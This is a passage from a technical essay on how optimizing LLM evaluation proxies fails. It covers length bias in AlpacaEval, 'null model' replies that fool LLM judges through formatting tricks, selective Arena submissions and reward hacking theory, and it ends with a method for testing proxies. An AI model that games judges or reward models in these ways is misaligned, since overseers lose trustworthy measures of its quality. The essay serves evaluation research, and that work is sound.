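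The 2025 figure is less easily explained by noise. Liu and colleagues think their correlations are lower because they tested stronger models, which are harder to rank. Their published scores support this. The seven models the Arena ranked lowest also had the seven lowest AlpacaEval scores. Among the other 16, AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena is only about 0.3, compared with about 0.74 for Arena-Hard-Auto. AlpacaEval gave Gemma 2 9B, ranked 74th in the Arena, 44.9 and Llama 3.1 405B, ranked 22nd, only 39.2.

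AlpacaEval's age may partly explain the decline. Its judge and baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, so a developer who ran the same version in 2026 would be using that model to compare its own answers with those of far more capable models. Tuning may also have contributed, but a correlation can't separate its effect from these other causes.

### High correlations for other reasons

A benchmark can also correlate closely with the Arena's ranking without measuring what voters like. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum word count. Its correlation with the style-controlled Arena ranking was 0.92 in the 2025 study, higher than that of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard-Auto. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, report a correlation of 0.91 with the Arena for a benchmark of questions that have objectively correct answers, in mathematics,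 coding and other subjects.

Among existing models, those that are better at obeying word limits also tend to be the ones people enjoy talking to, probably because better models tend to be better at almost everything. Training a model to obey word limits therefore wouldn't necessarily make people enjoy talking to it.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can detect small improvements either. In tests by Li and colleagues, MT-Bench correlated at 0.90 with the English Arena ranking, but only 23% of model pairs had MT-Bench scores with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard-Auto. If a developer used MT-Bench to compare two versions of one model, the difference in scores would mostly be noise.

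### Answer length as a lever

A more direct way to test a benchmark is to change one thing about a model and see how the score changes. Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for three of the six models, in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed | Concise, length-controlled | Normal, length-controlled | Detailed, length-controlled |
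|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

One extra sentence in the prompt raised Claude 2.1's uncorrected score slightly above GPT-4's normal score of 23.6%. Some of the extra detail would probably have pleased voters too, since Li and colleagues found that length influences preferences more than formatting does. But people would be unlikely to rate the same model at 23% or 64% depending on how much it wrote.

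The length correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(q + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + t)

Here q is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so making an already long answer longer has little further effect on the prediction. After fitting the regression, the researchers set ΔL to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

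Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is −0.4, φ is 0.8, t is 0 and every answer is 1.5 standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1.5), or about 0.72, so the uncorrected win rate is σ(0.32), or 58%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so this model would appear to beat GPT-4 Turbo only because its answers are longer.

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, whose scores still ranged over 12 points, down from 15. The detailed answers may really have been better, or the regression may have underestimated the effect of length, because it estimates that effect from variation among the answers within one set, whereas the new instruction lengthened the whole set.

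Correcting for length also gave developers a new way to cheat. They could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only the best ones intact, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

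Arena-Hard-Auto has the same weakness. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With a correction for length and formatting, the detailed answers scored 39.8 and the normal ones 41.7. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the corrected score through length or formatting. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only four simple instructions on three models, and training can produce subtler changes than a prompt can.

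### Open models tuned on preferences

Some open models seem to have gained a similar advantage through training. In March 2024, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, a small model tuned by direct preference optimization, was one of the leading entries on AlpacaEval. Its developers submitted the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The entry had an uncorrected win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, and its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude.

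Controlling for length moved the Snorkel model down eight places, to a win rate of 30.0%, and raised Claude 3 Opus to 40.4%. Two other open models tuned on preferences also fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say only that this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. They are right to be cautious, because preference tuning often lengthens answers even when developers aren't trying to raise AlpacaEval scores.

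Scores on Arena-Hard-Auto suggest that length was only part of the advantage.

| Model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's Mistral model | 34.9 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 15.8 | 30.2 | 37.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Even with length control, the Snorkel model matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but it scored little more than half as high as that version on Arena-Hard-Auto. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Arena-Hard-Auto entry doesn't appear to have used best-of-16, and a small model is likely to struggle more with technical prompts. Both scores also come from LLM judges. Showing that AlpacaEval gains exceeded real gains would require comparing the same models before and after preference tuning, both on AlpacaEval and in the Arena, which Dubois and colleagues didn't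 do.

### Winning without answering

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested the judges with "null models", which give the same reply to every prompt. The reply doesn't answer the prompt, but it exploits the format in which the judge receives the answers, so that the judge misreads what it is comparing.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
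|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Fixed replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so ordinary persuasion didn't easily fool the judge. A reply designed by hand to confuse the judge reached 76.8%, and an automated search for better wording raised that to the final score. The search used public prompts from a different dataset, so keeping the benchmarks' prompts secret wouldn't have prevented the attack. Length control increased the final score, which was 76.9% without the correction, because it rewarded the reply for being short.

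Zheng and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the null models, but anyone who wanted an answer would prefer a real one. If a null model came first on AlpacaEval and last in the Arena, adding it to the 38 models from 2024 would cut the correlation from 0.98 to about 0.83. The original correlation didn't reveal this flaw because every model used to calculate it gave real answers.

The null models are weaker evidence about ordinary training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy produces, and a normal chatbot is very unlikely to produce a null model's reply by chance. The more realistic danger for most developers is a gradual drift towards longer answers and heavier formatting.

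### Selecting models by Arena votes

Developers can also optimize for the Arena itself. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased models and published only the best score. By their count, Meta privately tested 27 models between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the Arena.

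This is best-of-n applied to whole models, with votes as the score. It can raise the published score either because the winner was lucky with its votes or because voters really prefer it.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, but noise that large means that picking the highest score from several submissions inflates the result even when the models are identical. The intervals extend about 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true strength.

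Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger gains, but their text is inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena points out that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone seems more reasonable.

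New votes don't remove the advantage of a model that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had scored about equally in internal tests. They received Arena scores of 1,097 and 1,059, a somewhat larger gap than luck would usually produce. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. I agree, as long as votes reflect what the developer wants to improve. Dubois and colleagues used the Arena as their standard but called it only a "silver standard", because voters may respond more to surface features than to factual accuracy.

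Arena promised that if a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. It also said that every developer may test multiple variants, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would limit private tests and require every score to be published permanently.

### Training on Arena prompts

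The Arena also gives developers training data, since companies that run their own models can record every prompt those models receive. Many prompts recur, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues examined appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of it. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

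| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But the training data may have made the model better at chat without raising its MMLU score, because MMLU doesn't test conversation.

Arena objected that Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge and isn't representative of the Arena. Singh and colleagues had justified using the benchmark because it agreed 98.6% with Arena rankings. That figure came from comparing existing models, so it can't show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with voters as with the judge. Arena's objection is correct, but it applies equally to developers who use Arena-Hard-Auto to decide whether a training run has worked.

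### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high Arena score that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked much lower when the Arena tested it. Singh and colleagues cite the episode as a warning that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one available to the public.

The experimental version's score couldn't be used to predict how people would rate a model that shared its name but that Meta had tuned differently. Real people had voted for the experimental version, so the problem wasn't a fooled LLM judge, and more votes wouldn't necessarily have lowered the score.

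## What the failures share and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, a proxy agreed reasonably well with something more trustworthy before anyone optimized the proxy. Optimizing it produced results ranging from real improvement to gibberish.

| Proxy | Evidence offered for it | How people optimized it | Trusted check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-style scores and ROUGE | BLEU: correlations of up to 0.99 across translation systems. ROUGE: agreement with judges on content | Reinforcement learning | Human ratings | Translations no better. Summaries much less readable with ROUGE alone, but not with a mixed objective |
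| BLEURT, COMET and BARTScore | Better agreement with human judgments than BLEU | Minimum risk training | Other metrics and inspection of the output | Collapse with BARTScore, and with BLEURT in some languages, but not with COMET |
| COMET and COMET-QE | Highest reported correlations with human judgments | Choosing among candidate translations | Professional translators | Better than beam search in 11 of 16 comparisons, worse in 5 |
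| Small reward models | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | A larger reward model | Trusted score rose, peaked and fell |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results | Choosing reward models for reinforcement learning | The trained policies' test results | Good for rejecting very poor reward models, not for choosing among the rest |
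| A cheap judge's rubric marks | 83% agreement with stronger judges on medical answers | Reinforcement learning | Three stronger models | Better answers by the rubric, worse ones when judged without it |
| AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks | Correlations of up to 0.98 with Chatbot Arena | Prompting, preference tuning and deliberate attacks | Mostly other benchmarks | Higher scores for longer answers, and top scores for replies that answered nothing |

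The BLEU, ROUGE and COMET results are the most reliable because people rated the optimized outputs. In most of the other cases, the trusted metric was itself a model or a benchmark.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such breakdowns into four types: causal, regressional, extremal and adversarial. All four occur in these cases, often together. They differ in how much damage they can do and how easily a developer can predict it.

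### Capability raises both scores

More capable models do better on almost every test, so two metrics can rank a varied set of models similarly even if they measure different things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for benchmarks that developers use as evidence of safety. It combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%. The table shows this score's Spearman correlation with several benchmarks, all scored so that higher is better.

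| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | An LLM judge likes its chat answers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Voters like its chat answers | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −0.50 |
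| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

If capability were the only link between MT-Bench and the Arena, the two would correlate at roughly 0.79 × 0.62, or 0.49, which would still look like respectable validation. Li and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.90, on a different set of models, so both scores probably also depend on something else they share, such as favoring certain styles of answer.

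Optimization raises the proxy score in whatever way is easiest. If that makes the model more capable, the trusted score should rise too. If it only teaches the model to obey word limits, as training on IFEval might, the trusted score may not move. The negative correlations in the table are an equally poor basis for predicting the effects of an intervention. More capable models were more sycophantic, but a developer may still be able to train a capable model to be less sycophantic.

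A metric can even measure one thing within a model and another across models. Ren and colleagues found this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcomes. The score can be a good way to compare methods for calibrating a single model, which means matching its confidence to its accuracy. Across chat models, though, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a more direct measure of calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. A developer who used the Brier score to find the best-calibrated model would mostly be choosing the most accurate one.

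This is the causal type in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, in which intervening on a system breaks the link between proxy and goal. In their example, a teacher's students take two tests whose scores are correlated partly because of general test-taking skill. Once the teacher trains that skill, scores on one test become a poorer guide to scores on the other. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar problem with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy trained with that model can then add words without adding information.

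### Noise comes along with quality

Suppose instead that the proxy's errors are pure chance. The highest-scoring outputs will still be partly good and partly lucky, which is the regressional type. If the proxy equals quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then

expected gain in quality = ρ² × gain in proxy score

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and quality among the outputs being compared. This works because ρ² is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality:

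ρ² = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With a correlation of 0.9, about 81% of the proxy gain is real. With 0.3, only 9% is.

Noise of this kind can't make the trusted score fall, because ρ² is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore reasoned that noise could explain why the gold score in their experiments rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it later fell. Their formulas also imply that training a new reward model on fresh labels during optimization should reduce the later fall but not the loss to noise.

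For instance, when a company submits identical models to Chatbot Arena and publishes the best score, ρ is zero, so the score is too high but the model is no worse.

Because this loss is predictable, a developer who knows ρ can discount the proxy gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this kind of loss the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* goes further and argues that the law is about things going wrong unexpectedly, so an expected loss is beside the point.

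The formula changes if the error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the version for normal variables with covariance C. For strong selection, the real share of the proxy gain is

(Var(quality) + C) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2C)

This is negative only if C is below −Var(quality), which can't happen when quality varies more than the error does. Quality usually does vary more across a wide range of models, but not always among one model's answers to a prompt.

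Majka and El-Mhamdi also proved that the correlation among the highest-scoring outputs falls to zero as selection gets stricter, even when quality keeps rising. They call this a benign Goodhart effect. A low correlation among those outputs therefore does not prove that optimization has started to do harm.

### Outputs missing from the validation set

BLEURT had been tested on ordinary translations, but training led the model to produce outputs on which nobody had validated the metric, such as a hotel review offered as the translation of "123". Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal type and describe two ways it can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that works only over the usual range, like a rule that longer answers are better. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change abruptly beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures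 it. *Embedded Agency* notes that an abrupt change makes this type harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

The amount of damage depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed three error distributions, with the error independent of quality. Quality is normally distributed in the first row and evenly spread between 0 and 1 in the others.

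| Error distribution | Average quality as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law (heavy-tailed) | Rises, then falls back to where it started |

With an exponential error that averages 0.1, quality would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9 and stay there. With a power-law error, strict enough selection chooses outputs almost entirely for their errors, so the whole gain disappears. This can happen even if the overall correlation is above 0.99. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is about what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough figures for one kind of error, not general limits.

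Selecting by a proxy with independent errors can't lower average quality below its starting point, however heavy the errors' tails. A better output needs a smaller upward error to reach a given score, so high-scoring outputs are always at least slightly better on average. Yet the summaries became far worse after training on ROUGE alone, as did the German translations after training on BLEURT. The most likely explanation is that these metrics' errors depended on quality, and that the metrics especially overrated some very bad outputs.

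El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that such dependence can do unlimited harm. In their example, errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so a developer who checked only those two statistics would see nothing wrong. But extreme errors are most common among the worst outputs, so strict selection drives quality down without limit.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep a policy near outputs that the proxy scores correctly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

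Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy can then add at least 10 points to its average score by making a very rare, very high score slightly less rare.

| Score exceeded | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The more extreme the score, the less divergence the policy needs. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the change in the first row would require a KL divergence of about 500.

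Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes quality rise without limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on ordinary chatbot text looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random text. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.4. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

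If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why the gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors there depended on quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. They give an example to show how little dependence is needed. Errors average zero at every level of quality, but the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right and mediocre ones erratically. The most extreme scores go to mediocre outputs, so strict selection brings quality back to average.

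### People who game the score

The adversarial type requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

People who game a metric usually exploit one of the other three weaknesses. A company that submits many variants to the Arena and publishes the best score benefits from noise. No validation set contained a null model's fixed reply. Prompting a model for more detail exploits the link between length and quality. Gaming differs from the other failures because someone is looking for the weakness, so its rarity in ordinary outputs offers little protection.

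Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this effect, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A correlation is evidence about optimization only if it is measured on the policy that the developer will optimize. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, include this requirement in their definition of a correlated proxy, which must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a particular base policy produces. For a chatbot, the situations are prompts and the actions are the base model's answers.

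They call such a proxy hackable if optimizing it fully gives a lower true reward than the base policy earns. One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a correlated proxy for journey time. Cars trained only to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left other drivers stuck.

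The definition leads to a guarantee:

gain in quality / σ(quality) ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The χ² divergence averages the factor by which each output's probability has changed, over the new policy's outputs, and subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor, so it penalizes very large changes much less.

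The formula splits the proxy into a part that tracks quality and a part that doesn't. A policy that stays close to the base policy can raise the second part by at most √χ² times that part's standard deviation. Any further rise in the proxy has to come from quality.

The earlier example of a policy with three possible answers, one of them rare and overrated, illustrates the guarantee. The correlation under the base policy was 0.88.

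| Best-of-n | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 0.83 | at least +0.078 | +0.101 |
| n = 16 | 3.88 | at least +0.019 | +0.019 |
| n = 100 | 36.7 | no worse than −0.30 | −0.28 |

The developer can calculate the guarantee from trusted scores on the base policy's answers alone. In this example, a developer who relied on it would correctly avoid n = 100.

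The guarantee is much harder to get with a real model, which has many possible answers. If proxy scores are normally distributed, ruling out harm requires that the proxy's correlation with the trusted metric, measured across answers to the same prompt, be at least 0.21 for best-of-2, 0.42 for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for best-of-100. The GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, enough only for best-of-2. Selection with a lower correlation may still be harmless, but the formula can't guarantee it.

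Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on χ² divergence in practice. They trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one for the trusted score. The base policy scored 16.37. Optimization without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalized results use the penalty strength that gave the best trusted score, which a developer who had only the proxy might not have found.

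### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a far stricter standard, calling a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms, because losing the kitchen's one point can cancel a gain in the other two rooms but never outweigh it.

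That changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise. The first policy scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

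A language model is a policy of this kind, so almost every proxy for its quality is hackable in this sense. But useful unhackable proxies always exist for a fixed, finite list of policies, which is another reason ranking existing models is much safer than training a new one.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking in practice. The definition counts a harmful change even if no training run would produce it. It is therefore a poor way to separate the seven cases, because it classifies the successes as hackable along with the failures. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which hacking occurs when the optimized policy is worse than the one it started from.

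### Why optimizing a proxy often works anyway

Developers routinely optimize proxies and often get better models. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that, with some care, reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. They cite Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimizing a proxy often improves true performance up to a critical point and then reduces it.

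Human judges confirmed several successes in the cases above: training summarization models on a learned reward, choosing translations by BLEURT or a combination of metrics, training translation models on MetricX with two further checks, and training models on rubrics to write research plans.

Proxy quality can't fully explain the different outcomes, because BLEURT was used in both a success and a failure. Choosing translations by their BLEURT scores reduced errors, while training on those scores produced the hotel reviews. The two cases used different translation models, but they also differed in how much the metric could be exploited, since selection can only return translations that the original model generated.

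The successes tend to have three things in common:

- Something besides the proxy score constrained the output, such as a likelihood objective, a KL penalty, a second metric or a comparison with other candidates.
- The starting model already produced mostly sensible outputs. Selection by BLEURT failed when Freitag and colleagues drew candidates from a weaker model.
- Optimization stopped before the trusted score had fallen far.

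Experiments within individual cases support each of these three factors. For example, the collapse stopped when Yan and colleagues added COMET to the BLEURT reward. No study varied the three factors together over several kinds of proxy, so it is an inference that they explain the pattern across all seven cases.

There are also exceptions. CometKiwi improved translations into Japanese even when it was the only metric used to choose among 1,024 candidates. COMET-QE made translations worse, although the candidates came from models that had won a competition.

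The published successes may also look easier to repeat than they are. Researchers often use the trusted metric to decide when to stop, how strong a penalty to apply or which version of a model to report. For instance, Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint, and Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the best penalty. A developer who uses the proxy because trusted scores are expensive can't make those choices as reliably.

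## Testing a proxy by optimizing it

A developer who can't get trusted scores throughout a project can often get them for one trial before adopting the proxy. In the trial, the developer optimizes the proxy on a small scale, in the way they plan to use it, and checks the results with the trusted metric.

Measuring a proxy's agreement with the trusted metric on existing outputs is a poor substitute for testing it by optimizing it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and fine-tuned some judges to reason before scoring and others to score immediately. The two groups of fine-tuned judges differed only slightly in their agreement with the gold judge, but they produced very different policies. The gold scores of policies trained with the immediate judges fell as their reward rose, while policies trained with the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

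A trial has four steps.

1. Write down the intended use, including the policy, the prompts, the optimization method and how far the optimization will go.
2. Optimize the proxy at several strengths, from none to somewhat more than planned.
3. Score the outputs at every strength on the trusted metric, using the same prompts each time.
4. Find where the two curves part.

Suppose the proxy score rises by 10 points at each of three successive checks, while the trusted score changes by +4, 0 and −2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, calls the second result a plateau and the third divergence. A plateau wastes computing power, and divergence makes the model worse. A developer who optimizes slightly harder than planned also learns how close the plan comes to either.

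Every check needs new trusted scores because the proxy's accuracy can change when the outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM checker that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### Starting with best-of-n

Best-of-n is the natural first trial because it needs no training. The developer generates a pool of outputs for each prompt, picks the one the proxy scores highest among the first 4, 16, 64 and so on, and compares each pick with a random output from the same pool. If people rate the outputs, nested samples save some work, because the top-scoring output of 64 is also the top-scoring output of the first 16 in a quarter of cases and then needs only one rating.

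Intermediate values of n matter because quality could peak before the largest n. Tan and colleagues had people rate translations only at n = 1 and n = 1,024, so the ratings show a large overall gain but not whether quality peaked in between. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at an n of about 16 to 32 and then declined slightly, though these metrics may have scored good translations with unusual wording too low.

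Reading the outputs that the proxy chooses also helps. Amrhein and Sennrich first noticed COMET's problem with numbers and names by reading the translations it chose alongside those chrF++ chose from the same samples, and their later measurements confirmed the weakness.

### Why passing does not clear a proxy for training

A proxy that passes a best-of-n trial may still fail as a training reward. Tan and colleagues compared the two uses on English-to-Chinese translation with 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They selected translations with CometKiwi and reproduced a published method that uses a larger version of CometKiwi as a training reward. Higher is better in every column, including MetricX, where scores are negative.

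| Method | BLEU | chrF++ | Remedy | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.6 | −3.50 | 70.9 |
| Best of 8 | 31.7 | 27.2 | 65.3 | −2.84 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 20.3 | 60.6 | −3.97 | 69.8 |

Best-of-8 improved all five scores, but reinforcement learning worsened them all. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods used different versions of CometKiwi, and nobody rated these translations. Still, the larger version is the stronger metric, so a weak proxy probably doesn't explain the decline. With BLEU added to the reward, the trained model scored about as well as the original or better on every metric.

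One reason for the difference is that best-of-n usually draws too few outputs to include rare ones. Suppose that one output in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy. A best-of-16 trial on 500 prompts draws 8,000 outputs, so it has about an 8% chance of including at least one exploit. A training run with 1,000 steps and 1,024 outputs per step would draw about ten exploits at the original rate, and rewarding the first few makes later ones more likely. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of score differences, which best-of-n ignores.

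Failing a best-of-n trial is more informative than passing one. If quality falls at a small n, the proxy is scoring worse outputs too highly, and the policy already produces those outputs often, so training would begin with them.

A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore also needs to do a short training run and score each saved checkpoint with the trusted metric. Mahmoud and colleagues collected scores like these to measure the exploitation rate.

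One run may not be enough to test a proxy. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs against the same LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. At that rate, a single run would have a 50% chance of looking fine, and three runs would have a 12.5% chance of all looking fine. Mahmoud and colleagues could run each setting only once, so they couldn't measure this variation.

### Choosing a held-out evaluator

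When people can't rate every checkpoint, a held-out evaluator can do most of the scoring. It must not be part of the reward or be used to choose checkpoints or tune prompts. It also shouldn't share training data or a model family with the proxy, because of the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues found in translation.

A different family offers less independence than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLM judges from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

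effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

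*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem in comparisons of chatbot answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and at 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, so mixing strong and weak judges may add more independence than mixing companies. Adding weaker judges doesn't always make the majority verdict more accurate, because they make more mistakes.

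Neither experiment used outputs optimized against a judge. Optimization favors outputs that the training judge overrates, so evaluators that share its errors could be even less reliable on optimized outputs than they were in these experiments.

### How many human comparisons

Human raters should make at least the final comparison. For each prompt, a rater sees one output from the optimized model and one from the original, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one. If optimization made no difference, the optimized model should win half the time.

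Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate to 45%, with a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The required number of comparisons is

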